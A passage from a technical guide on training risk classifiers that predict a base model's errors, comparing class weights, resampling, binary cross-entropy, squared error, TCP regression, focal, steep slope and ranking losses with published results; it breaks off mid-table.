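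Each dog photograph has a definite label and the base model gives it a definite answer, so its true chance of error is either 0 or 1. The classifier outputs 0.4 only because it cannot distinguish the photographs the base model gets wrong from those it gets right. Similarly, the 700 inputs at 0.30 in the invented table could each have a 30% chance of error, or they could be 210 certain errors and 490 certain right answers that this risk classifier cannot distinguish. A classifier with more informative inputs might separate the errors from the right answers in the second case, but not in the first.

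The distinction affects what to do with a rejected input. A human reviewer can correct the model's label for a dog, but can only guess at the smudged digit. More training data for the base model may help with the dogs, while the digits need a better scan.

### Rare errors and class weights

When errors are rare, a risk classifier can reach a low loss by giving low risk values to everything. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, trained risk classifiers for two image networks on ImageNet, with cross-entropy as one of the losses. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifiers trained with cross-entropy accepted almost all the right answers and almost all the wrong ones. They attribute this to the large majority of right answers and to how hard it is to tell right answers from wrong ones on such varied images. The next section covers the loss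 they propose instead, along with other alternatives.

The experiment is weaker evidence against binary cross-entropy than it appears. The error labels came from the base model's own training images, which has the drawbacks described earlier. Also, with an error rate of about 16%, even well-calibrated risk values may rarely exceed 0.5, so the ranking could still be useful at a lower threshold.

Rare errors can contribute much of the loss under plain binary cross-entropy. In the invented example, errors are 7% of the samples but account for 1,205 of the 1,785 nats of loss, about two-thirds.

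Rare errors cause trouble early in training because the first updates mostly teach the network that errors are rare. If every risk value starts at 0.5, a batch of 100 samples with 7 errors pushes the logits up by a total of 3.5 and down by 46.5. The developer can avoid this by setting the initial output bias to the log-odds of the error rate, here ln(0.07/0.93) = −2.59. The upward and downward pushes then cancel, and the loss starts near 0.254 instead of 0.693. Larger batches also help, since about 10% of batches of 32 contain no errors at an error rate of 7%, and 85% contain none at 0.5%.

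#### What a weight does

A common response to rare errors is to multiply the loss on each error by a weight w greater than 1. The expected loss becomes −wp ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its minimum moves from p to

r′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The odds of r′ are w times the odds of p, so the weight adds ln w to every logit. The usual w is the ratio of right answers to errors, which gives both groups the same total weight. In the example, w is 9,300/700, or about 13.3, which adds 2.59 to every logit. This shift is equal and opposite to the starting bias of −2.59, so the weight cancels what the classifier would otherwise learn about how rare errors are.

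| Error rate in the band | Logit | Logit with the weight | Risk value with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.15 | −1.73 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 1.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.99 | 0.95 |

The order of the bands is unchanged, and so is the AUROC. But the weighted scores average 0.31 on data with an error rate of 0.07. Treated as probabilities, they give a loss of 0.439 nats per sample, which is worse than always predicting 0.07. A threshold of 0.5 now flags the top three bands and catches 77% of the errors, up from 26% without weights. A threshold of 0.07 on the original scores flags exactly the same inputs, so this gain doesn't require weighting.

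To recover the probability, the developer subtracts ln w from the logit, or equivalently computes

r = r′ / (r′ + w(1 − r′)).

A weighted score of 0.85 then becomes 0.30 again.

#### Resampling

Changing the proportion of errors in the training data has a similar effect. Random oversampling repeats errors, and random undersampling discards right answers. If the developer keeps one right answer in w, or repeats each error w times, the expected loss has the same minimum as with a weight of w. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the correction in terms of the two error rates. If the training data has the error rate π′ and the inputs met in use have π, the correction multiplies the odds of each risk value by

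[π / (1 − π)] / [π′ / (1 − π′)].

For balanced training data and an error rate of 7% in use, this factor is 1/13.3, the same factor that undoes the weight. It is needed whenever the training data contains an artificial share of errors. For example, half of the training examples for Cano-Páez and colleagues' radiation-fault detector were errors. If only 1% of answers were errors in use, an output of 0.9 from a detector trained on such data would mean an error probability of about 8%.

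If the data has the same proportions as the invented table, balancing it by undersampling discards 8,600 of the 9,300 right answers. Oversampling keeps every sample, but it shows the classifier each error about 13 times per pass, which makes errors easier to memorise. The developer must also split the data before oversampling, or copies of the same error will end up in both the training and the test samples.

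SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between an existing example and one of its nearest neighbours in that class. The correction above does not work for SMOTE. In Liu's tests, it raised the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu hypothesises that this is because interpolation changes which inputs appear in the rare class as well as how many there are. When the labels mark errors, the new examples' labels are also guesses, because a point halfway between two inputs that the base model got wrong is labelled 1 even though it has no known correct answer.

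#### Evidence on probabilities and rankings

The best evidence comes from medical prediction, where the mathematics is the same but the rare event is a disease or a death rather than a model's mistake. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether ovarian tumours were malignant, with 2,695 training patients, of whom 518 had a malignant tumour. They trained on the original data and, separately, on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case.

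Balancing the data made the predicted probabilities too high. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues estimated the constant that has to be added to the logits to make the average prediction right. It was about 0.05 for the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 for the balanced data. The theory predicts −ln(2,177/518) = −1.44, which is in the middle of that range. In simulations with an event rate of 1%, the constant was −4.5 or lower, again close to the predicted −ln 99 = −4.6. After they refitted only this constant on the original data, the correction still needed was nearly zero in all but one of their settings.

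Balancing raised the share of malignant tumours caught at a threshold of 0.5 from about 30% to about 70%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave similar results.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) later extended these findings to more flexible models. They retrained gradient-boosted trees, random forests and a neural network, among other models, on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. Oversampling lowered the AUROC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01, and balancing made the predicted probabilities less accurate. Many studies of balancing methods would have missed this loss of accuracy, since none of the 71 empirical studies reviewed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports a measure of calibration.

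Liu's results are more favourable to balancing. On five public datasets with tree-based models, class weights raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.861 and SMOTE raised it to 0.867, but undersampling lowered it to 0.839. The clinical study was much larger, so a gain of this size is a reason to test weights on a particular problem but not to use them by default.

#### When a weight changes more than the scale

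A weight cannot improve the ranking of a classifier that already represents every p exactly, but it can change the ranking of one too simple to do so. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve, where the weights determine which part of the curve the line follows most closely.

Weighting errors shifts a risk classifier's training toward the low-risk bands. A small mistake of size δ in a band's logit raises the unweighted loss by about ½ p(1 − p)δ² per sample. In the invented table, the two lowest bands account for 31% of the total penalty for such mistakes. With w = 13.3, their share rises to 57%, while the 0.60 band's share falls from 14% to 4%. A simple classifier trained with the weight should therefore be better at separating safe inputs from slightly risky ones, but worse at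 picking out the few riskiest. This would suit a system that accepts only the safest answers, but not one that sends only the few riskiest inputs to a reviewer.

Large neural networks behave differently because they can fit every training label without trading one off against another. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on the weight. Networks with different weights agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time, while networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78% of the time. Removing images of one class from the training set did have a lasting effect.

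L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the importance weights' influence, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on the same kind of images.

These experiments measured which class the networks chose, not how well they estimated probabilities, but they suggest that the real shift in a deep risk classifier may be smaller than ln w, by an amount that depends on the regularisation and on when training stops. The correction formula, which subtracts the full ln w, would then make the risk values too low. Liu's results are consistent with this. The average gap between predicted and observed rates was 0.052 without balancing and only 0.058 with class weights, but 0.186 with undersampling. A developer who uses weights should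 therefore estimate the shift on held-out data with the natural error rate.

The sensible default is to train with an unweighted loss, start the bias at the log-odds of the error rate and choose a threshold that suits the application. Weighting the loss is worth trying when the risk classifier is small or when training has to stop after a few passes over the data. The developer should keep the weights only if they improve the ranking on held-out data.

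### Training the risk classifier

The following pseudocode trains a risk classifier without class weights. The validation samples are taken from the training part, so the calibration and test parts stay untouched.

```
freeze the base model
for each held-out sample (input, label):
    y = 1 if base_model(input) != label, else 0
    store (x, y), where x is what the risk classifier will see

split the samples into train, validation, calibration, test
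e = mean of y over train
output_bias = ln(e / (1 - e))

bce(z, y) = max(z, 0) - y*z + ln(1 + exp(-|z|))

best = infinity
waited = 0
while waited < 5:
    for each shuffled batch (x, y) in train:
        z = risk_classifier(x)
        take a gradient step on the mean of bce(z, y)
    v = mean of bce over validation
    if v < best:
        best = v
        save the parameters
        waited = 0
    else:
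        waited = waited + 1

restore the saved parameters
risk value of a new x = 1 / (1 + exp(-risk_classifier(x)))
```

The loop stops once the validation loss has not improved for five passes in a row, and it returns to the best version. Stopping on validation loss matters more here than in ordinary classification. Byrd and Lipton cite earlier work showing that a network's loss on held-out data can begin to rise while its accuracy is still improving, because its probabilities become too extreme. A developer who stops on accuracy would keep training through this stage and make the risk values less accurate.

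The validation loss is noisy when errors are rare. For the five-band scores, its standard error is 0.005 nats with 10,000 samples and 0.017 with 1,000. Comparisons between passes are more precise than these standard errors imply, since they use the same samples each time, but a small validation set is still a good reason to wait several passes before stopping. If the developer does use a weight, they should subtract the estimated shift from the logits and then compute the validation loss without the weight, because a weighted loss would be lower for the distorted scores.

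Totakura and Chakraborty used a simpler scheme. They trained the risk classifier for a fixed five passes, compared with 50 for the base model, and made the penalty on large parameters 100 times as strong. Both choices limit memorisation, although a fixed number of passes may not suit other data. Their risk classifier ended in two output units with a softmax rather than one with a sigmoid. The two designs are equivalent, since a softmax over two scores is the sigmoid of their difference.

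When training ends, the developer should compare the best validation loss with the loss from always predicting the error rate e, which is −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e). If the two are about the same, the classifier has learned nothing from its inputs that predicts errors. More examples of errors or more informative inputs might help, but a class weight is unlikely to.

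## Binary cross-entropy compared with other losses

Binary cross-entropy is minimized in expectation when the classifier predicts each sample's true probability of error. Some other losses share this property. Some researchers deliberately choose a loss that lacks it, because a classifier trained with one might still rank samples better when there are few errors to learn from. Comparing losses therefore requires algebra to find each loss's optimum and experiments to see how well classifiers trained with each loss learn from real data.

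### Squared error on the error labels

The squared error for one sample is (r − y)². If the base model gets a fraction p of similar inputs wrong, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at r = p. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, squared error would give the same risk values as binary cross-entropy.

The two losses differ in how they get there. With a sigmoid output, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the logit is

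2(r − y) · r(1 − r).

The gradient of squared error with respect to the logit is the gradient of binary cross-entropy, r − y, multiplied by 2r(1 − r), which is close to zero when r is near 0 or 1. If the model gets a sample wrong and the classifier gave it a risk of 0.01, the gradient has size 0.99 under binary cross-entropy and 0.02 under squared error. Training with squared error therefore barely corrects the classifier's most confident mistakes. A higher learning rate would make up for this if all the risk values were alike, but not if they range from 0.01 to 0.60.

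Squared error also gives little weight to errors in small probabilities. Predicting a risk of 0.001 for inputs with a 1% chance of error adds 0.000081 to the expected squared error, the same as predicting 0.509 for inputs with a 50% chance. Binary cross-entropy penalises the first mistake about 87 times as much as the second. In the invented table, a small mistake of size δ in a band's logit raises the expected squared error by about p²(1 − p)²δ² per sample. The two safest bands account for 7% of the total penalty for such mistakes under squared error, compared with 31% under binary cross-entropy, and the two riskiest bands account for 69%, compared with 44%. Squared error could therefore suit a small risk classifier that only has to pick out the riskiest inputs for a reviewer.

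Squared error's weak response to confident mistakes can also help when some error labels are wrong. Suppose a sample is mislabelled as an error (y = 1) and the classifier predicts a risk of r = 0.001. Under binary cross-entropy, the sample adds 6.9 nats to the loss, and its gradient with respect to the logit has a magnitude of almost 1, the maximum. Under squared error, it adds about 1 to the loss, and the gradient's magnitude is only 0.002. Mislabelled samples still affect the optimum, but a few of them cannot dominate training.

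Squared error after a sigmoid is not convex in the logit, so even a linear risk classifier can get stuck at a poor solution. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, list the same loss, up to a rescaling of the logit, as the Savage loss. They class both it and the logistic loss (binary cross-entropy) as able to estimate probabilities, but only the logistic loss as convex.

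### Regression on the true class probability

ConfidNet, whose features and training data earlier sections described, replaces the error label with a graded target, the base model's probability for the correct class (TCP). If c is ConfidNet's sigmoid output, the loss for one sample is

(c − TCP)².

A high c means high confidence, so 1 − c plays the part of the risk value.

Corbière and colleagues chose the true class probability (TCP) because it separates errors from right answers much better than softmax confidence does. With K classes, an answer is always right if its TCP is above 1/2, since no other class can have a higher probability, and always wrong if its TCP is below 1/K. Between these values, it can be either. On CIFAR-10 they found very little overlap between right and wrong answers in this range, and they suggest this may be because modern networks are overconfident.

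However, these guarantees apply only to the real TCP, which depends on the label, and not to ConfidNet's estimate of it. For example, if the base model gives the correct class a probability of 0.98 on half of a group of similar inputs and 0.02 on the other half, the best estimate for the whole group is 0.50.

#### Expected TCP can put inputs in the wrong order

Predicting the expected TCP minimizes the squared error. The expected TCP is the sum of q(k)s(k) over all classes, where q(k) is the probability that k is the correct label and s(k) is the base model's softmax probability for k. If the base model is perfectly calibrated, q(k) = s(k), and the expected TCP is the sum of the squared softmax probabilities.

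For the outputs (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), this is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. For (0.48, 0.48, 0.04), it is about 0.46. A perfect TCP regression would therefore rate the second input as safer, although the base model has a 50% chance of being right on the first and 48% on the second. The misordering can be much worse with many classes:

| Base model's probabilities | Chance of being right | Expected TCP |
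|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 48% | 0.46 |
| 0.70, with the rest spread evenly over 999 classes | 70% | 0.49 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

Softmax confidence would rank all four inputs correctly. The problem cannot arise when a calibrated base model has only two classes, because the expected TCP then always rises with the chance that the model's prediction is right. It matters little when nearly all of the base model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because TCP is then nearly equal to the correctness label.

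Corbière and colleagues also tried dividing TCP by the softmax confidence, which makes the target exactly 1 for every correct prediction and below 1 for every error. But the expected ratios for the first two inputs in the table are 0.76 and 0.96, so the misordering becomes larger. If the base model's top two classes have similar probabilities, the ratio is close to 1 whichever of them is correct.

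#### Why a graded target can still help

Because TCP also varies among right answers, the classifier can learn from near misses as well as from errors. Suppose, for example, that a calibrated base model with two classes outputs 0.7 and 0.3. It gets 30% of such inputs wrong, so the error label has a standard deviation of 0.46. TCP is 0.7 on the right answers and 0.3 on the errors, so its standard deviation is 0.18. Part of this reduction is only a change of scale, because the expected TCP changes 0.8 times as fast as the chance of being right. After correcting for scale, 25 samples with TCP targets are as informative as 100 samples with error labels.

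The extra information comes from the base model's probabilities, so it is less useful when those probabilities are poor. When they are perfectly calibrated, as in this calculation, the softmax confidence already gives the chance of error and a second model adds nothing. TCP regression should therefore help most when errors are rare and the base model's probabilities are informative but imperfect.

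#### ConfidNet's results

When Corbière and colleagues fine-tuned their copy of the base model's feature layers, they lowered the learning rate and turned off dropout to keep the copy close to the original. Fine-tuning with dropout on brought no improvement.

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) repeated the image classification experiments five times in a longer follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*. The table gives the averages in percent, with the spread over the runs for AUPR-Error.

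| Dataset | Base model | AUPR-Error, softmax confidence | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet | AUROC, softmax confidence | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 47.25 ± 1.67 | 59.72 ± 1.90 | 97.28 | 97.89 |
| MNIST | small convolutional | 36.08 ± 3.60 | 45.45 ± 3.75 | 98.49 | 98.72 |
| SVHN | small convolutional | 46.20 ± 0.50 | 48.64 ± 1.08 | 92.93 | 93.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 48.37 ± 0.69 | 53.72 ± 0.55 | 91.18 | 92.05 |
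| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 71.30 ± 0.41 | 73.55 ± 0.57 | 85.85 | 87.17 |

ConfidNet did better than softmax confidence on every dataset. Its AUPR-Error was much higher on MNIST and 2 to 5 points higher elsewhere, but its AUROC was only 0.2 to 1.3 points higher. On the CamVid street scenes, which appear only in the 2019 paper, AUPR-Error was 50.51% for ConfidNet and 48.53% for softmax confidence. Fine-tuning doubles the computation, but Corbière and colleagues report that the fine-tuned version still predicted failures better than an ensemble of two base models did.

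#### TCP against binary cross-entropy

They also trained the same network on right and wrong labels, using binary cross-entropy, focal loss and a ranking loss. These are the AUPR-Error figures from the two papers, in percent, with softmax confidence added for comparison:

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | TCP regression | Binary cross-entropy | Focal loss | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
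| SVHN | 48.18 | 50.72 | 50.00 | 49.96 | 48.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.36 | 49.94 | 47.95 | 47.76 | 44.04 |
| CamVid | 48.53 | 50.51 | 48.96 | – | – |

On all three datasets, TCP regression performed best and binary cross-entropy did better than softmax confidence. Corbière and colleagues think that TCP regularises training by giving finer information about each answer, especially when there are few errors. They compare it to knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger network's probabilities instead of plain labels.

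The differences between the losses are less certain than those between ConfidNet and softmax confidence. The follow-up reused the single-run figures from 2019 for this comparison, and single runs can be far from the average. For example, ConfidNet scored 49.94% on CIFAR-10 in a single run but averaged 53.72% over five runs. TCP's 0.7-point lead on SVHN could easily be chance, while its 2-point lead on CIFAR-10 is more convincing.

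The comparison with binary cross-entropy also changes both the target and the loss. Training with squared error on labels that mark each prediction as right or wrong would separate the two effects. Corbière and colleagues say they tried this and it did worse than TCP, but they give no figure.

A shortage of errors does not fully explain the results either. CamVid has plenty of errors because every pixel is a sample, yet TCP's lead there was twice as large as on SVHN. Neighbouring pixels often share the same mistake, so the effective number of errors may be much smaller than the count. The results for the ratio of TCP to softmax confidence fit their explanation better. The ratio did worse than plain TCP on CIFAR-10, at 48.78%, but better on CamVid, at 51.35%, which they attribute to CamVid's larger number of errors.

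In all these comparisons, the networks learned from the base model's own training images, on which it makes few errors. Binary cross-entropy might match the other losses if the networks learned from held-out data with many errors.

### Focal loss

Focal loss comes from object detection, where a network has to reject a huge number of easy background regions for each real object. It multiplies each term of binary cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks when the prediction is already good:

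ℓ = −y(1 − r)^γ ln r − (1 − y) r^γ ln(1 − r).

With the usual setting γ = 2, focal loss reduces the cross-entropy loss to 1/400 of its value for a right answer with predicted risk r = 0.05, but only to 90% for an error with the same r, so training concentrates on the hard samples.

The factor also moves the optimum away from p and towards 0.5. With γ = 2, an ideal classifier would give inputs with a 1% chance of error a score of 0.15, and inputs with a 60% chance a score of 0.54. The order of the inputs does not change, and the developer can recover the probability from

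p / (1 − p) = [r²/(1 − r) − 2r ln(1 − r)] / [(1 − r)²/r − 2(1 − r) ln r].

Focal loss should help when easy right answers take up so much of the training that the classifier neglects the other samples. This is less likely for a risk classifier than for an object detector, because many hard samples are errors on inputs that look safe, and the classifier may see nothing that distinguishes them from right answers. Concentrating training on them does not make them more predictable. In Corbière and colleagues' experiments, focal loss was within 0.2 points of binary cross-entropy on both datasets.

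### Steep slope loss

Luo and colleagues proposed the steep slope loss after finding that other losses gave almost every ImageNet answer a passing score. It first squeezes the logit into the range from −1 to 1:

s = z / (1 + |z|).

The loss is then

- exp(−a·s) − exp(−a) for an error, and
- exp(b·s) − exp(−b) for a right answer.

The positive constants a and b set how steep the two curves are. z is the risk logit, so an error's loss falls as z rises. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite signs, which would contradict the paper's own description. Luo and colleagues also divide the logit by the length of the output layer's weight vector, though leaving this out changed the AUROC by less than one point.

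Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the optimum:

s = [ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(a / b)] / (a + b).

The score therefore rises with the log-odds of an error, but not linearly. Luo and colleagues used a = 3 and b = 1 for a vision transformer (ViT), an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, so an ideal classifier reaches a logit of 0 when p = 0.25. When the chance of error is below about 0.6% or above about 95%, the formula gives a value of s beyond its limits. Training then keeps pushing the logit outward, and the score no longer separates inputs within either range.

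The table shows the scores that an ideal classifier would give to the five bands of the invented example after the sigmoid:

| Chance of error | Binary cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Steep slope, a = 3 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

A steep slope score of 0.5 corresponds to a true chance of error of 0.25. Comparing losses at a threshold of 0.5 therefore favours steep slope, which flags inputs with a chance of error between 0.25 and 0.5 that a calibrated score would not flag.

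#### The ImageNet experiment

Luo and colleagues started each risk classifier from a copy of a trained image network and fine-tuned it on the 1.2 million ImageNet training images. They tested it on the 50,000 validation images and on versions of them with a different visual style, changes designed to fool the base model, or heavy blur. The table gives the AUROC in percent when both the base model and the risk classifier were vision transformers.

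| Images | Base model's accuracy | Binary cross-entropy | Focal loss | TCP regression | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 60.1 | 73.7 |
| Stylised | 15.9 | 49.1 | 46.0 | 57.3 | 67.7 |
| Adversarial | about 6 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Defocus blur | 31.8 | 50.1 | 51.3 | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| Glass blur | 28.8 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 70.2 |
| Motion blur | 43.2 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 58.4 | 69.5 |
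| Zoom blur | 39.7 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 62.5 | 70.9 |

Steep slope loss had the highest AUROC in every row. It also came first on the original images when Luo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for the base model, the risk classifier or both.

Despite its better ranking, the steep slope classifier's scores were not safe to use on adversarial images. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepted 83% of the original images, and the base model's error rate fell from 16.1% on all original images to 11.9% on the accepted ones. The classifier also accepted 76% of the adversarial images, and the base model was wrong on 93% of those accepted.

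#### What the experiment says about binary cross-entropy

An AUROC of 51.6% is barely above chance, and the likeliest explanation is that the classifier trained with binary cross-entropy had learned almost nothing. Luo and colleagues multiplied its loss on errors by 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the AUROC stayed between 50.8% and 52.1%. The weights did change how many errors it flagged at a threshold of 0.5:

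| Weight on errors | Errors flagged | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 46.0% |
| 15 | 94.5% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 0.3% |

A classifier behaves this way when it gives nearly every input the same score. The weight moves that score across the threshold, so the classifier goes from accepting everything to rejecting everything. The change happens at a weight of about 10, which suggests a constant risk value near 1/11, or 9%. That would be the base model's error rate on its own training images, well below its 16% error rate on new images.

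Some of steep slope's advantage may come simply from its larger gradients. Luo and colleagues measured the average gradient reaching the classifier's features, and it was more than twice as large for steep slope as for binary cross-entropy. This difference could matter because every classifier trained for only one pass through the data, with a learning rate of 0.00001. They did, however, choose the settings that worked best for binary cross-entropy and focal loss.

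Binary cross-entropy did much better in the same paper when combined with the class-balanced loss, a published method that weights each group by its effective number of samples. Its AUROC rose to 65.6%, and that of focal loss rose to 69.5%, compared with 73.3% for steep slope. With a ResNet-50 as the base model and a vision transformer as the risk classifier, class-balanced focal loss reached 73.8% and steep slope 74.2%.

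It is not clear why this method succeeded where plain weights failed. With Luo and colleagues' setting, the effective number cannot exceed 1,000, so any two groups with several thousand samples each get almost equal weights. If they calculated the effective number from the whole training set, the weights can hardly explain the gain, and something else about the training must have differed.

The main ImageNet table also omits softmax confidence, so the experiment does not show whether any of the risk classifiers was worth training. In Corbière and colleagues' experiments, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of about 86% on CIFAR-100. The datasets differ, but an AUROC of 73.7% on ImageNet is not obviously better than the base model's own confidence would achieve.

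Luo and colleagues report softmax confidence results for two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 91.5% for softmax confidence, 92.1% for TCP regression and 92.2% for steep slope. On MNIST, TCP and steep slope had almost the same AUROC, but TCP had a higher AUPR-Error (45.9% compared with 40.9%). Steep slope did not have the large advantage on these datasets that it had on ImageNet.

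#### A probable mistake in AUPR-Error

Steep slope's AUPR-Error of 10.3% on ImageNet looks wrong. A random ranking would score 16.1%, the base model's error rate, and a classifier with an AUROC of 73.7% should score well above that. AUPR-Error depends only on the order of the scores, so moving them all up or down cannot change it, although Luo and colleagues say it is high when a classifier accepts almost everything.

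A reversed sign would explain the figures. It would rank the safest inputs first, so a better classifier would get a lower AUPR-Error, as happens throughout the ImageNet results. On the stylised images, where chance is 84.1%, focal loss had an AUROC below 50% and an AUPR-Error of 85.9%, while steep slope had an AUROC of 67.7% and an AUPR-Error of 75.1%. The CIFAR-10 results, which came from ConfidNet's published code, do not have this problem. The AUROC figures may still be correct, but the ImageNet AUPR-Error figures are not a sound basis for choosing a loss.

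### Pairwise ranking loss

A ranking loss compares two samples at a time. For an error with logit z₁ and a right answer with logit z₂, the logistic version is

ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂))).

The loss is small when the misclassified sample has a higher logit than the correctly classified one, so it is a smooth substitute for AUROC that gradient descent can optimize.

At the optimum, the difference between two inputs' logits equals the difference between their log-odds of an error. The ideal logit is therefore the one under binary cross-entropy plus an unknown constant that is the same for every input. The developer can estimate this constant on held-out data if the application needs probabilities. Changing the share of errors in the training data does not change the optimum, so the developer can safely discard some of the samples the model got right to save time.

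A ranking loss makes sense when only the order matters, for example when a reviewer always checks the 300 riskiest inputs of the day. When errors are rare, however, a batch may contain none, which leaves no pairs to compare, so the classifier learns nothing from it. With binary cross-entropy, the classifier still learns from the correct predictions in such a batch. This may be one reason why Corbière and colleagues' ranking loss, which they applied within each batch, scored below softmax confidence on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

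#### A risk model for matching records

In *Towards Interpretable and Learnable Risk Analysis for Entity Resolution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a risk model to rank a base model's labels by how likely they are to be wrong. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as the same scientific paper or product. The base model labels each pair of records as matching or not matching.

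The risk model uses simple rules that people can read. For example, two records with different publication years are unlikely to describe the same paper, so if the base model labels such a pair a match, the label is suspicious. Decision trees generate the rules from labelled data, keeping those that cover enough pairs and whose pairs nearly all have the same label. The rules are one-sided, so this one provides no evidence either way about two records with the same year.

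Chen and colleagues then borrow from finance, treating each rule as a stock and each pair of records as a portfolio of the rules that apply to it. Each rule has an average, which is the share of pairs meeting it that really match, and a variance, which expresses how uncertain that share is. The model uses learned weights to combine these averages and variances into a normal distribution, cut off at 0 and 1, for the probability that the two records match. It also treats the base model's output as a rule, with more weight the further that output is from 0.5.

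The final score is the value at risk, a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the label is wrong, so it is not a calibrated risk value. Suppose the base model labels two pairs as not matching. The estimated probability of a match centres on 0.20 for both, but the standard deviation is 0.05 for the first and 0.15 for the second. At a confidence level of 90%, their values at risk are about 0.26 and 0.40. The score therefore ranks the second pair as riskier, whereas a single best estimate would treat the two almost alike.

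Chen and colleagues learn the weights and variances with the logistic ranking loss on labelled data, such as the validation data left over from building the base model. This loss is a smooth substitute for AUROC, so their claim that it exactly maximises AUROC is a little too strong. The printed formula also includes pairs of samples with the same error label and pulls their scores together, although those pairs do not affect AUROC.

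They report that the model found mislabelled pairs considerably more accurately than existing methods. They compared it with risk scores that do not learn from error labels and with a rule-based system that they adapted to the task. The result supports training a risk model on errors, but it does not show that a ranking loss is better than binary cross-entropy for this purpose.

### Training the classifier and the rejector together

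All the losses above leave the base model fixed. A different approach trains the base model together with the rule for rejecting inputs, so that training can neglect some hard inputs and focus on the rest.

This approach usually assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and c to a rejection, where c is below 0.5. The best policy, known as Chow's rule, rejects an input when the chance of error is at least c and otherwise predicts the most likely class. Training cannot minimise this loss directly because it changes in jumps, so each method needs a smooth substitute.

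A good substitute has been hard to find. Charoenphakdee and colleagues report that training a separate classifier and rejector together is theoretically justified only for two classes, and only with the exponential loss or losses based on the hinge loss. For more than two classes, they cite Ni and colleagues, who argued that the optimum of the joint loss may not agree with Chow's rule and found that an ordinary classifier with a confidence threshold could do better in practice.

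Their own method avoids estimating probabilities. If c is 0.2, the system only needs to know whether some class has a probability above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The method gives each class k a score g(k) and minimises

c·φ(g(y)) + (1 − c) · (the sum of φ(−g(k)) over the other classes),

where y is here the correct class and φ is a decreasing function such as ln(1 + e^(−g)). At the optimum, g(k) is positive only if class k has a probability above 1 − c. At most one class can meet this condition, and the system rejects the input if none does. The method also works with choices of φ that cannot estimate probabilities at all. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found some of these useful when the training labels contained mistakes.

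Joint training should be most useful when the developer is still building the base model and already knows the rejection cost c. Its output is a decision for one value of c, so changing c requires retraining. It cannot be used when the base model is fixed or comes from another company.

The same idea applies to a fixed base model if errors are weighted by 1 − c and right answers by c. In binary cross-entropy, this is the class weight w described earlier, set to (1 − c)/c. For c = 0.1, the weight is 9, and a weighted score of 0.5 corresponds to a 10% chance of error.

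Developers who can retrain the base model may also change its loss so that its softmax confidence better predicts its errors. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* for networks that recognise actions from several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They noticed that when the network was wrong, its combined confidence was often lower than its confidence from one kind of input alone. They added a penalty for such drops, and artificial training examples that mix features from different inputs. They still used softmax confidence as the score, and improved AUROC over the best earlier method by at most 1.63%.

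### Choosing a loss

Binary cross-entropy is the sensible starting point because it trains the classifier to output a probability, and none of these experiments shows another loss to be reliably better. TCP regression is the best-supported alternative and is worth trying when errors are scarce. The developer should choose between the two by comparing how well they rank held-out samples by risk.

| Loss | What the score means | When to choose it |
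|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | The chance of error | By default, and whenever the application needs a probability |
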